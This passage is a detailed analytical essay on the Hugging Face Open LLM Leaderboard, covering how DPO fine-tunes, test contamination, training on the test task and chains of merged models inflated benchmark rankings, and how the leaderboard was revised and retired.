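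The same weights could get two quite different averages. Hugging Face tested the same version of Yi-34B-Chat twice, eleven days apart, using a different 16-bit number format each time. The average was 63.2 in one run and 65.3 in the other, almost entirely because the GSM8K score rose from 19.8 to 31.9. This gap was unusual. The averages of two entries for the smaller Yi-1.5-6B, also in different formats, differ by only 0.03.

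The leaderboard also put chat models at a disadvantage by giving every model the same plain prompt, even though developers train chat models with particular markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. When a user pointed out that Yi models did much better with their own format, clefourrier replied that the leaderboard did not yet allow custom instructions. Some apparent differences in ability may therefore have reflected how well models handled an unfamiliar prompt.

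### Which tests moved the average

The average gave each of the six tests the same weight, so a change in a model's average was

$$\Delta A = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\Delta_{\text{ARC}} + \Delta_{\text{HellaSwag}} + \Delta_{\text{MMLU}} + \Delta_{\text{TruthfulQA}} + \Delta_{\text{Winogrande}} + \Delta_{\text{GSM8K}}).$$

A model that gained 30 points on one test and none on the other five raised its average as much as a model that gained five points on all six. Equal weights would have given the tests equal influence only if they had all been equally easy to improve on.

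In December 2023, xxyyy123 complained in *Brainstorming*, a discussion on the leaderboard's page, that models made by "merging and DPO" had filled the top ranks at every size, and that the ranking no longer showed which open models were good. Another participant listed the largest gain over the base model that any fine-tune of Mistral-7B had achieved on each test. The last two columns of the table below are derived from those gains.

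| Test | Largest gain over Mistral-7B | Points added to the average | Share of summed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +13.1 | 2.2 | 15% |
| HellaSwag | +5.1 | 0.9 | 6% |
| MMLU | +1.1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | +30.6 | 5.1 | 34% |
| Winogrande | +4.2 | 0.7 | 5% |
| GSM8K | +35.3 | 5.9 | 39% |

The gains add up to 89.4 points, and TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for 65.9 of them, or 74%. The six figures may come from six different models, so no single fine-tune may have come close to the combined gain of 14.9 points on the average. Each figure also reflects the best score people had reached on that test in a great many attempts, by any means, including training on material close to the test questions.

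Fine-tuning changed MMLU scores little because models learn most of the knowledge it tests during pretraining. DPO had also hardly changed Tülu 2's MMLU scores. Fine-tunes of Mistral-7B typically scored above 80 on HellaSwag already, which left little room to improve. GSM8K has a public training set of similar problems, and many models started from a low score. A developer who wanted to rank higher would therefore gain the most by training on maths problems and using whatever raised TruthfulQA scores. Even if no developer intended this, with thousands of models on the leaderboard, the top models would tend to be those that happened to do well on the two tests where scores varied most.

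The autumn update is further evidence that fine-tunes' ranks depended on the choice of tests. When Hugging Face added the three new tests, clefourrier reported that the order of pretrained models barely changed, while many fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters or more changed places. Better fine-tunes were often better on only some tests, unlike better pretrained models, which were usually better on all of them.

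The most useful entries in the archive for judging a training method are pairs of models from one developer whose names differ only by a DPO label. The user 0-hero submitted several such pairs to the leaderboard in March and April 2024, all with the same architecture as Mistral-7B. If the names are accurate, the score differences within each pair are the effect of adding DPO.

| Model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
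|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter-0.1-7B | +1.5 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| Matter-0.1-7B-boost | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.4 | −0.1 |
| Matter-0.1-Slim-7B-C | +1.2 | +3.0 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| Matter-0.2-7B | +1.5 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +0.4 |

The average rose in all four pairs, and ARC and HellaSwag rose a little each time. But TruthfulQA and GSM8K again accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. These pairs suggest that DPO on this developer's data improved some test scores without much damage to general knowledge, which models can lose during fine-tuning. Three of the four gains are smaller than the difference between the two runs of Yi-34B-Chat, so a gain of this size is weak evidence unless it appears in several pairs.

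Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the DPO loss caused it, because the archive has no control like Zephyr's, which replaced DPO with SFT on the preferred answers. A high rank without a matching "before" model is even weaker evidence. Hugging Face described some high-ranking entries as the product of more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging, so nobody could credit their scores to one method.

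The average also left out most of what preference tuning is meant to improve. Five of the six tests involved no writing, and none measured whether people liked a model's answers. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* recommended the Open LLM Leaderboard for finding the best base models and Chatbot Arena for finding the best chat models. In the December discussion, a staff member similarly said that fixed tests accurately measure quality on certain tasks, but that people should combine them with something closer to real use. A DPO model could therefore be a clearly better assistant without scoring any higher on this leaderboard, and a higher score did not necessarily mean that it had become a better assistant.

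Participants in the discussion suggested adding more tests like MMLU, keeping questions secret, generating fresh questions and checking for contamination. Each had a drawback. Secret tests would require users to trust whoever ran them, and one participant doubted that contamination checks could ever be accurate enough to avoid endless arguments. Hugging Face staff said they were building a tool to detect contamination, but later put the work on hold.

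### The second version

In June 2024 Hugging Face archived the leaderboard and opened a new one with six different tests. It gave three reasons: models had reached human-level scores on some of the old tests, some models showed signs of contamination (especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA), and some tests contained errors.

Two of the new tests measure knowledge. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, and GPQA consists of science questions that experts wrote to be difficult for anyone outside their field. MuSR consists of long puzzles such as murder mysteries, and MATH Level 5 uses the hardest problems from a collection of school maths competition problems. BIG-Bench Hard combines 23 tasks, from logic to detecting sarcasm. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, such as including a certain keyword.

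Hugging Face also changed how it calculated the average. If random guessing earns a score of $c$ on a test, a raw score $s$ became

$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s - c}{100 - c}.$$

The company illustrated the reason with two imaginary models and two tests. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a multiple-choice test with two options per question. Model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to B's 25. But guessing would earn about 50 on the multiple-choice test, so neither model has shown any real ability on it. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, which gives B the higher average, 5 to A's 2. The old average didn't correct for guessing, so a point on Winogrande, where guessing earns 50, counted the same as a point on GSM8K, where it earns almost nothing.

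Some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the change. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.02 and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct second with 36.67. The initial top ten all came from companies and included no hobbyists' merges. This is weaker evidence against the old scores than it seems, because Hugging Face had started with a hand-picked list of well-known models and had not yet tested most of the others. Better evidence is that some models with high marks on GSM8K scored close to zero on MATH Level 5. MATH is much harder, so a drop was likely, but these models had apparently learned one kind of problem and little general maths.

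The new tests also revealed possible drawbacks of fine-tuning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, while its base model scored 19.67. Some chat models did considerably worse than their base models on MATH, which Hugging Face attributed to the chat models being too wordy. On IFEval, however, the format favours models that have learned to follow instructions. A chat model could therefore gain on one part of the new average and lose on another, and the average alone would not show where it had improved or declined.

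Scoring faults also continued. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its code had rejected some correct MATH answers because of their formatting, and rescored 3,751 submissions. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average MATH score rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

### Closure and replacement

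The leaderboard closed in March 2025. On 14 March, burtenshaw announced on the Hub that it was "completed, retired, dead", and listed other leaderboards to use instead. burtenshaw gave no direct reason, but called it more sustainable to share the work than to keep "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". Cost and ageing tests probably both contributed, since Hugging Face had been running everything on spare computing time and had already had to replace all of the tests once. By the end, the leaderboard had evaluated over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

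Some hobbyists missed the leaderboard. Quazim0t0, whose best model had reached 112th place, thanked the team for the "incentive and information to make better models" and asked how to test models privately. Another user complained that people could no longer compare their own models with official figures.

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, which collects scores from tests that others run. Developers store results in a standard file alongside their model, and a leaderboard on each participating test's page displays them. Any user can submit a score for any model, though InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the model's owner can hide it. Each test comes with instructions for reproducing results, and every change to a score is publicly recorded. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) acknowledges that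 these measures won't stop people from training on test questions.

The system has a "verified" badge for results that someone has reproduced, but it seems to be rare. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI developer VIDRAFT checked 1,108 scores on 44 of these leaderboards and found none with the badge. VIDRAFT has a stake in the rankings because its own model led 11 of the 44, though its scores lacked the badge too. Hugging Face now also lets developers run long tests of AI agents on its servers, and *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes one such run with six open models. But the company no longer puts every submitted model through the same tests, so anyone comparing two training methods needs to check first that both sets of scores came from the same code and prompts.

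## Test questions in the training data

Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on new questions. For claims about DPO, contamination is worst when the test questions are in the preference pairs, because gains that came from the data then look like gains from DPO, even in a before-and-after comparison.

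### TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback and Nectar

In late 2023 a leaderboard user called HDiffusion pointed out, in the discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, that the preference data behind Zephyr and Starling included prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the six tests in the leaderboard's average. Anyone could have noticed this, because Nectar labels each prompt with its source and UltraFeedback's makers had listed TruthfulQA among their sources. Participants traced ten models in the leaderboard's top 20 to the two datasets, some only through a parent model.

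SaylorTwift, who led Hugging Face's work on contamination, tested ten suspect models and reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. He said Hugging Face would flag them and hide flagged models by default. There was good reason to doubt the finding for two of the models. Upstage had trained one, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, on a version of UltraFeedback from which the Allen Institute for AI had removed the TruthfulQA prompts, and the other was a fine-tune of SOLAR.

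The Allen Institute knew from its work on Tülu 2 that UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA questions. Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that included a model trained on UltraFeedback, so their published DPO results have no TruthfulQA scores. This kept the overlap from distorting the averages, but it also removed the comparison's only test of truthfulness.

Preference pairs can leak a test even if nobody copies the answers. GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers partly on truthfulness, so for a TruthfulQA prompt, the chosen answer would tend to avoid the popular misconception and the rejected answer would be more likely to repeat it. DPO then widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and the leaderboard's TruthfulQA score measures almost the same gap. Suppose a model gives the true answers to a question a combined probability of 0.02 and the false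 ones 0.03, for a score of 40%. If training raises the first probability to 0.03 and lowers the second to 0.015, the score rises to 67%. TruthfulQA's 817 questions make up at most 1.3% of UltraFeedback's prompts, but Zephyr's recipe goes through the data three times.

### What the detectors miss

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) collects 566 entries from contamination checks of training datasets and models. It divides the methods into those that search the training data and those that examine only the model.

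The simplest way to find test questions in training data is to search for shared text. A program splits each test question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and flags the question if any run also occurs in the training data. OpenAI used matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Searches like these raise false alarms on multiple-choice tests, because two different questions can have the same list of options. They also miss reworded questions.

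The second fault can be serious. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test questions, and the models reached GPT-4's level on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Their detector retrieves the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, then asks a language model whether any of them is a rewording of it. It found previously unknown contamination in widely used training sets. But its results depend on how similar two questions must be for the language model to match them, and people disagree about that threshold too. Yang and colleagues count a reworded question as contamination, while Hugging Face staff wrote in early 2024 that it was "probably not".

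Searching also requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most language models have no public figures on overlap between training and test data. Developers can check their own data thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's, for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

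Hugging Face had only the weights for most models on the leaderboard, so it used a test based on likelihood. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. A program measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each test question and compares it with a baseline from a reference model that supposedly hasn't seen the question. It then reports the share of questions, from 0 to 1, that the suspect model appears to have trained on. One user suggested checking any model above 0.9 by hand.

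Users who tried the program got confusing results, which they shared in Hugging Face's *Discussion thread* on contamination techniques. The table combines some of these results with readings that Abacus.AI published for its model Smaug-72B in *Smaug 72B v0.1*.

| Model tested | Reference model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity-v1, reading that led to its flag | Not stated | 0.96 | – |
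| Trinity-v1, a user's rerun | Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-7B | – | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-7B | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MoMo-72B-DPO | Llama-7B | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Smaug-72B | Llama-7B | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Trinity-v1 was one of the models Hugging Face had flagged. Another user spent a day trying to reproduce the 0.96 and never got above 0.75. Mistral-7B, almost all of its fine-tunes, and Meta's Llama-2-70B had very high readings on GSM8K. Either nearly all of these models had seen the questions or the program's readings are too high on this test. Either way, a high GSM8K reading is of little use for judging any particular model.

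The choice of reference model can also hide contamination. According to *Smaug arrives!*, Abacus.AI's reference for the smaller Smaug-34B was bagel-34b-v0.2, the model it had fine-tuned to make Smaug-34B. If bagel-34b-v0.2 had already been trained on the test questions, Smaug-34B would not appear unusually familiar with them by comparison.

A participant in the thread also objected that the method had been tested on equal numbers of contaminated and clean examples, when in practice clean cases may be far more common. Suppose 5 of 100 models are contaminated, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It will flag 4 contaminated models and 19 clean ones. A flag is a reason to look at the training data, and it is convincing mainly when someone can find the test questions there, as with Nectar.

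### Garrulus and Turdus

In early 2024 one developer deliberately contaminated a model and published the result as Garrulus. According to the model card, *UDKai_Garrulus*, the developer took NeuralMarcoro14-7B, a high-ranking model, and trained it for two epochs of DPO on slightly modified questions from Winogrande. Each question has one gap and two candidate words, so it converts easily into a preference pair, with the correct word in the chosen version and the wrong word in the rejected one. The training used about 1,200 items and took a few minutes on a single processor. Garrulus became the first 7-billion-parameter model to average more than 75 on the leaderboard.

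The higher Winogrande score was unsurprising, but other scores also rose. *udkai_Turdus* (Hromada, 2024) gives figures for Turdus, a second version trained for one epoch instead of two.

| Test | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | Turdus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
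| Average of the five | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

In *so whats the hypothesis?*, a discussion that fblgit opened, Garrulus's developer offered two explanations. The training might have improved how the model handles language or exploited the way the leaderboard's testing program scores answers. The table fits the second explanation somewhat better. The three scores that rose all depend on the probabilities of ready-made answers, and DPO on Winogrande pairs trains a model to raise the probability of a right sentence relative to a wrong one. MMLU, which compares only option letters, barely moved, and GSM8K, which needs a written answer, got worse. However, these are single runs with small changes, so the pattern could be chance.

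Another participant proposed a better experiment, which was to train the same model on an equal number of Winograd-style questions that are not in the test. If its ARC score rose by as much, the gain would come from practising that type of question, not from contamination.

MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, pointed out that every 7-billion-parameter model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B at the time appeared to be contaminated, mostly through merges with Garrulus or Turdus. Hugging Face then flagged both models.

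### Smaug-72B

In early 2024, Smaug-72B became the first open model to average more than 80 on the leaderboard, scoring 80.48. Abacus.AI had fine-tuned it from MoMo-72B-DPO, a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen-72B. The fine-tuning used preference pairs built from ARC and HellaSwag, which were both leaderboard tests, and from MetaMath, a public set of maths problems.

Abacus.AI presented Smaug to demonstrate a new loss function, DPO-Positive. Ordinary DPO can make the chosen answers less likely, as it did with Zephyr. Abacus.AI found that this happens when the chosen and rejected answers are almost identical, as when they differ in one step of a calculation, and designed DPO-Positive to prevent it. The weakness in DPO is real and the fix may well be good, but Smaug's rank is poor evidence for it, because Abacus.AI introduced the new loss and new data together and started from a model that others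 had already trained with DPO.

distantquant, in *Model is Overaligned, Unusable and gamed for the leaderboard*, complained that Smaug did not do nearly as well on other tests. Its MT-Bench score was 7.76, against 8.4 for miqu-1-70b, a model of similar size, and lower even than the 8.09 of the much smaller Starling-7B. The case was not one-sided. distantquant had to correct a score on another test, EQ-Bench, from 70.96 to 79.75, which made Smaug look much better, though still behind miqu's 82.91. An Abacus.AI employee answered that the project was about reasoning and that the company had put less work into conversation.

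The employee also denied that Smaug had trained on test questions, and said that the pairs came from the "train and val parts" of HellaSwag and ARC. Test makers publish the training split for training, so using it breaks no rule. Training on the validation split is less clearly acceptable, because leaderboards sometimes use that split as the test. For example, the metadata in *udkai_Turdus* show that Hugging Face took Winogrande scores from the validation split. The employee did not make clear whether Smaug had trained on the validation questions or Abacus.AI had kept them to check progress.

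### Training on the test task

Even if Smaug was not trained on any test questions, it was trained on the same kind of question from the same source. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, and their term also covers milder practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They are concerned that developers do it to different degrees, which makes scores hard to compare.

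They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, with the same program and settings as the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their reports, and fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until $\log C$ reaches a threshold $c_e$, then rises at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

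The team then trained every model on the same data, with three passes through it, before testing again. The data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' advantage shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant. Models also moved in the rankings by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places.

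Memorised questions could also explain the newer models' lead, so the team varied the format. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual form, where the program compares the probabilities of complete answers. A large lead appeared when the team rewrote the same questions with lettered options, like MMLU's, and the lead on MMLU disappeared when they removed the letters. Models that had memorised the questions should have kept an advantage in either format, so much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from being better at lettered multiple choice.

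This also limits how much fresh questions can help a leaderboard. Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR for its second leaderboard partly because contamination seemed unlikely there. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models led on both, and that this lead disappeared after the same multiple-choice practice. On MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, the practice removed only 19% and 33% of the lead, perhaps because the practice questions were less like those tests.

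The team also tested 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, with similar results and a smaller initial gap. They didn't sort the models by training method, so the study doesn't show whether DPO models had more training on maths and multiple choice than others. But its dividing date falls almost exactly at the start of the DPO boom, so comparisons between a DPO model from 2024 and an RLHF model from mid-2023 probably also reflected different amounts of this training. A fairer test would first give both models the same extra training on these tasks. But heavy fine-tuning could change the chat behaviour produced by preference tuning, so the test would show what each model can learn to do, which may not be how the released version behaves.

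### Memorised answers in Qwen models

Comparing one model before and after DPO avoids most of these problems. Both versions have the same base, so any test questions in its pretraining data should raise both scores, and the effect should largely cancel out when the scores are compared. This matters because Sainz and colleagues list reports of contamination for several popular bases, including five test sets for Mistral's first model and three for Llama 2. Recent work on reinforcement learning suggests that the effect doesn't always cancel out.

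In 2025 researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen models got better at maths tests after reinforcement learning with spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces the gains mainly to contamination, although it had looked as though the training brought out an ability the models already had. The evidence comes from an audit of the MATH-500 test and experiments on a new, clean benchmark, where spurious rewards gave no meaningful benefit and only rewards for correct answers produced consistent improvement.

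*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after such training. In one experiment, the researchers showed the model only part of a problem and measured how closely its continuation matched the original text and how often it still reached the right answer. They focused on problems the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. On MATH-500, these problems showed signs of memorisation. On LiveMathBench, which the researchers treat as free of leaked questions, training brought no discernible improvement in this experiment, and ordinary accuracy rose only marginally. The newer Qwen3-8B had the same pattern of contamination, while models from the Llama and OLMo families had none.

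Further training can make a base model give answers that it had memorised but wasn't using, and these will look like improvement in a before-and-after comparison. The experiments used reinforcement learning on maths problems, so they don't show that DPO does the same, but they do show that it is risky to judge any training method by Qwen's scores on old maths tests alone. Zephyr and Tülu 2 started from Mistral and Llama 2. The finding for Llama is mildly reassuring, but contamination in the base model could still affect a measured gain.

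### Contaminated models that people liked

Several users objected when Hugging Face hid models flagged for contamination, because they liked using those models. In *Potential data contamination*, one user said go-bruins-v2.1.1 was the best model for role-playing in fantasy games, ahead of models with up to 30 billion parameters. Another preferred it for humour and emotional dialogue. Hugging Face staff agreed that contamination didn't necessarily matter for such uses, since role-playing doesn't require school maths, and said they could flag a model without removing it. In the discussion of Garrulus, a participant recalled NewHope, a contaminated coding model that its makers had deleted. A volunteer kept a copy online because people reported that it worked well.

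The objection is sound but incomplete. Test questions can be good training material, and a model that has seen a few hundred of them has usually trained on much else. But then the evidence that the model is good comes from its users. Phil337, who tested many of these models privately, also liked go-bruins but found that it failed nearly all of the hard questions that Mixtral Instruct mostly got right. Mixtral Instruct is a larger model with a lower average. Phil337 estimated go-bruins' true average at about 66, compared with 75 on the leaderboard.

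### How much of DPO's gain contamination can explain

Phil337 guessed that repeated merging and fine-tuning had inflated scores by five to eight points. The guess rests on private testing and on the assumption that contamination from each parent model adds up, so it is not a measurement. The results already described give a rough upper limit on the inflation from a single round of DPO.

The four Matter models on the old leaderboard gained an average of 1.75 points from DPO, about two-thirds of it on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Even if contamination caused all the gains on those two tests, DPO would still have added about 0.6 points. Contamination probably caused only some of those gains, because training a model to prefer truthful answers should raise its TruthfulQA score even without contamination. A five-point rise on TruthfulQA after DPO therefore doesn't prove contamination, though some users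 took it as proof. fblgit noticed TruthfulQA scores rising even after the test's questions were removed from the training data, but gave no figures.

Tülu 2 is a cleaner check because Ivison and colleagues excluded TruthfulQA, which removed the known overlap. DPO on UltraFeedback produced almost no gain on the remaining fixed tests. The average across MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and a programming test changed by about +0.2 points at 7 billion parameters, +0.8 at 13 billion and −0.8 at 70 billion.

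Exposure to TruthfulQA's prompts can't account for much of Tülu 2's far larger gains on AlpacaEval, which uses different questions and has GPT-4 compare complete written answers. Contamination could therefore explain a large part of what DPO seemed to add to leaderboard averages, but little of what it added to chat scores. To measure the effect directly, one could train two DPO models from the same SFT model, one on the original UltraFeedback and one on the Allen Institute's cleaned version, and compare their TruthfulQA scores.

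## Merged models at the top of the ranking

Phil337's complaint about inflated scores was mainly about merges, which are models made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. Merging takes almost no compute. In the winter of 2023–24, people took the highest-scoring fine-tunes on the Open LLM Leaderboard, merged them, applied DPO to the result and merged again. The top-ranked models that resulted looked like successes for DPO, although DPO was only one of many things that had gone into them.

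### How merging works

A fine-tuned model has the same weights as its base model, in the same places, with slightly different values. Anyone can therefore combine two fine-tunes of one base weight by weight. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, describe the common methods, of which the simplest is averaging. If $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of model $i$, the average of $N$ models is

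$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i.$$

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) combines two models at a time. It treats each set of weights as an arrow from the origin and moves along the arc between the arrows instead of the straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between them and $t$ runs from 0 (all first model) to 1 (all second model),

$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2.$$

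The average of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71, while their SLERP midpoint has length 1. But two fine-tunes of one base model have nearly the same weights, so the angle between them is small and SLERP gives almost the same result as an ordinary weighted average.

Task arithmetic works with differences from the base model. It adds up what each fine-tune changed, scales the sum by a chosen number $\lambda$ and adds it to the base:

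$$\theta_{\text{TA}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

With $\lambda = 1/N$ this is the plain average. Here is an example with three weights and two fine-tunes.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.54 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.57 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
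| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.64 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

Weight 3 rose by 0.20 in model A and fell by 0.10 in model B. Task arithmetic adds the two changes, so they partly cancel. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) is designed to prevent this. It first drops each model's smallest changes, here B's change of 0.04 to weight 1. Then, for each weight, it finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction, so it keeps A's full change to weight 3 and discards B's.

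DARE ("drop and rescale") randomly deletes a share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half, A's change of 0.20 becomes either 0 or 0.40. People often apply DARE before TIES and call the combination DARE-TIES.

### Why fine-tunes of one base can be combined

Yadav and colleagues cite experiments in which networks that shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, while averaging networks that shared none could make accuracy collapse. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so all the fine-tunes of one base model stay in the same "basin", a region of weights where the model makes few errors, and their averages lie there too.

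In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) mixed the weights of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna-7B in 36 different proportions and measured the probability each mixture assigned to 10,000 passages of text. The results were close to those of the three original models combined in the same proportions. On this measure, merging did no damage, but the mixtures scored between the original models rather than above them.

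*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes mergekit, the tool that made merging popular. Users don't need to program. They write a short text file that names the models, the method and the settings, and the file is easy to share and reuse. Mergekit loads only the weights it needs at each moment, so it runs on a laptop without a graphics processor. It can also stack layers from several models into a larger one, which was the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B.

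### From Cybertron to Marcoroni

People merged models that winter without planning it as an experiment. They changed models, data and methods all at once and seldom published their failures. But most of them named the parent models, so a reader can trace one lineage from the start.

Cybertron v2 is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B. *Model Card for una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16* (Xavier M., 2023) lists its training methods as SFT, DPO and "UNA", a technique with no published code or paper at the time. On 5 December 2023 the model ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models, with an average score of 69.67. The dataset list in fblgit's *una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16* includes the Allen Institute's cleaned version of UltraFeedback, which leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts, so there is no particular reason to suspect that the preference data was contaminated.

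The user Q-bert then merged Cybertron v2 with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a fine-tune for maths, to make *MetaMath-Cybertron*. A second SLERP merge, which Q-bert describes in *MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling*, added Starling-7B. Starling's makers had trained it with reinforcement learning on Nectar, so TruthfulQA prompts could now have influenced the merged model.

The developer AIDC-ai-business then applied DPO to Q-bert's merge and released the result as Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its TruthfulQA score was about five points higher than its parent's, and a user soon reported the model as suspect in the discussion *AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*. The developer replied that it had used parts of three public preference datasets and removed possible duplicates. Users had found TruthfulQA prompts in two of those datasets, Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback.

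The evidence that Marcoroni was contaminated was only circumstantial. In a private test by Phil337, it scored 57 to its parent's 61, but that upload was faulty, and the corrected version did much better. Phil337 also doubted that, without contamination, DPO could add five points on TruthfulQA to a model already descended from a DPO model, but then suggested that fine-tuning a merge might make it more "stubborn", so that it ignored more of what it had learned in pretraining, including popular falsehoods. Marcoroni then disappeared from the Hub, and Hugging Face closed the discussion without deciding whether the model was contaminated.

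### Marcoroni's descendants

By then others had built on Marcoroni. *Rabbit-7B-v2-DPO-Chat* (2023), dated 12 December, merges Marcoroni with its parent, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, and applies DPO. The same developer's *Rabbit 7B DPO Chat* uses go-bruins-v2 as the other parent. The recipe in viethq188's *LeoScorpius-7B* also merges Marcoroni with its parent, but the description above the recipe lists two different parents. A DPO version of LeoScorpius reached first place on the leaderboard after its TruthfulQA score rose from 63.95 to 68.83.

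That DPO version became a parent of Trinity-v1, one of the models Hugging Face flagged. The company EmbeddedLLM combined 14 Mistral-7B models with DARE-TIES and merged the result with Trinity to make *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1* (2023). Maxime Labonne, who writes popular tutorials on building language models, merged this with Marcoroni to make *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, which averaged 73.01 and became the best 7-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard. Marcoroni was therefore an ancestor on both sides. Labonne's recipe uses the same SLERP settings as viethq188's recipes for LeoScorpius and the first Rabbit.

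Argilla then applied DPO to Labonne's model, as described in *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B Slerp*. Labonne merged the result with another UNA model from Cybertron's developer to make *Beagle14-7B* (2024), then applied DPO to the merged model to make *NeuralBeagle14-7B* (2024). On 16 January, six weeks after Cybertron v2 took first place, Labonne called NeuralBeagle14, which also descended from Marcoroni, "(probably) the best 7B model you can find".

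After Marcoroni was deleted, nfaheem used somebody else's re-upload of it as the base for a TIES merge called *Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge*. One of the other models in the merge was the deliberately contaminated Turdus.

People at the end of such a chain often did not know what was in their models. In a leaderboard discussion about MistralTrix-v1, kno10 traced the model back through four others to LeoScorpius and its training data. MistralTrix's developer, a self-described amateur, had run DPO for about an hour on a merge that scored well and had not known anything might be wrong with it. The developer also pointed out that Hugging Face's flags on two of the ancestors linked to a discussion where a search for their names found nothing. One name did appear there, but only in a screenshot.

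In rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, participants traced several such chains, including the one from Marcoroni to NeuralBeagle14, and concluded that hundreds of models might be contaminated. Labonne agreed that all of them should be flagged, "including mine of course", and began building new merges from cleaner parents. The chains show that contamination could have spread, but not how much of it survived four or five rounds of averaging.

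### Where the extra points came from

Test scores are available for three models in the lineage, as well as for the base model they all share.

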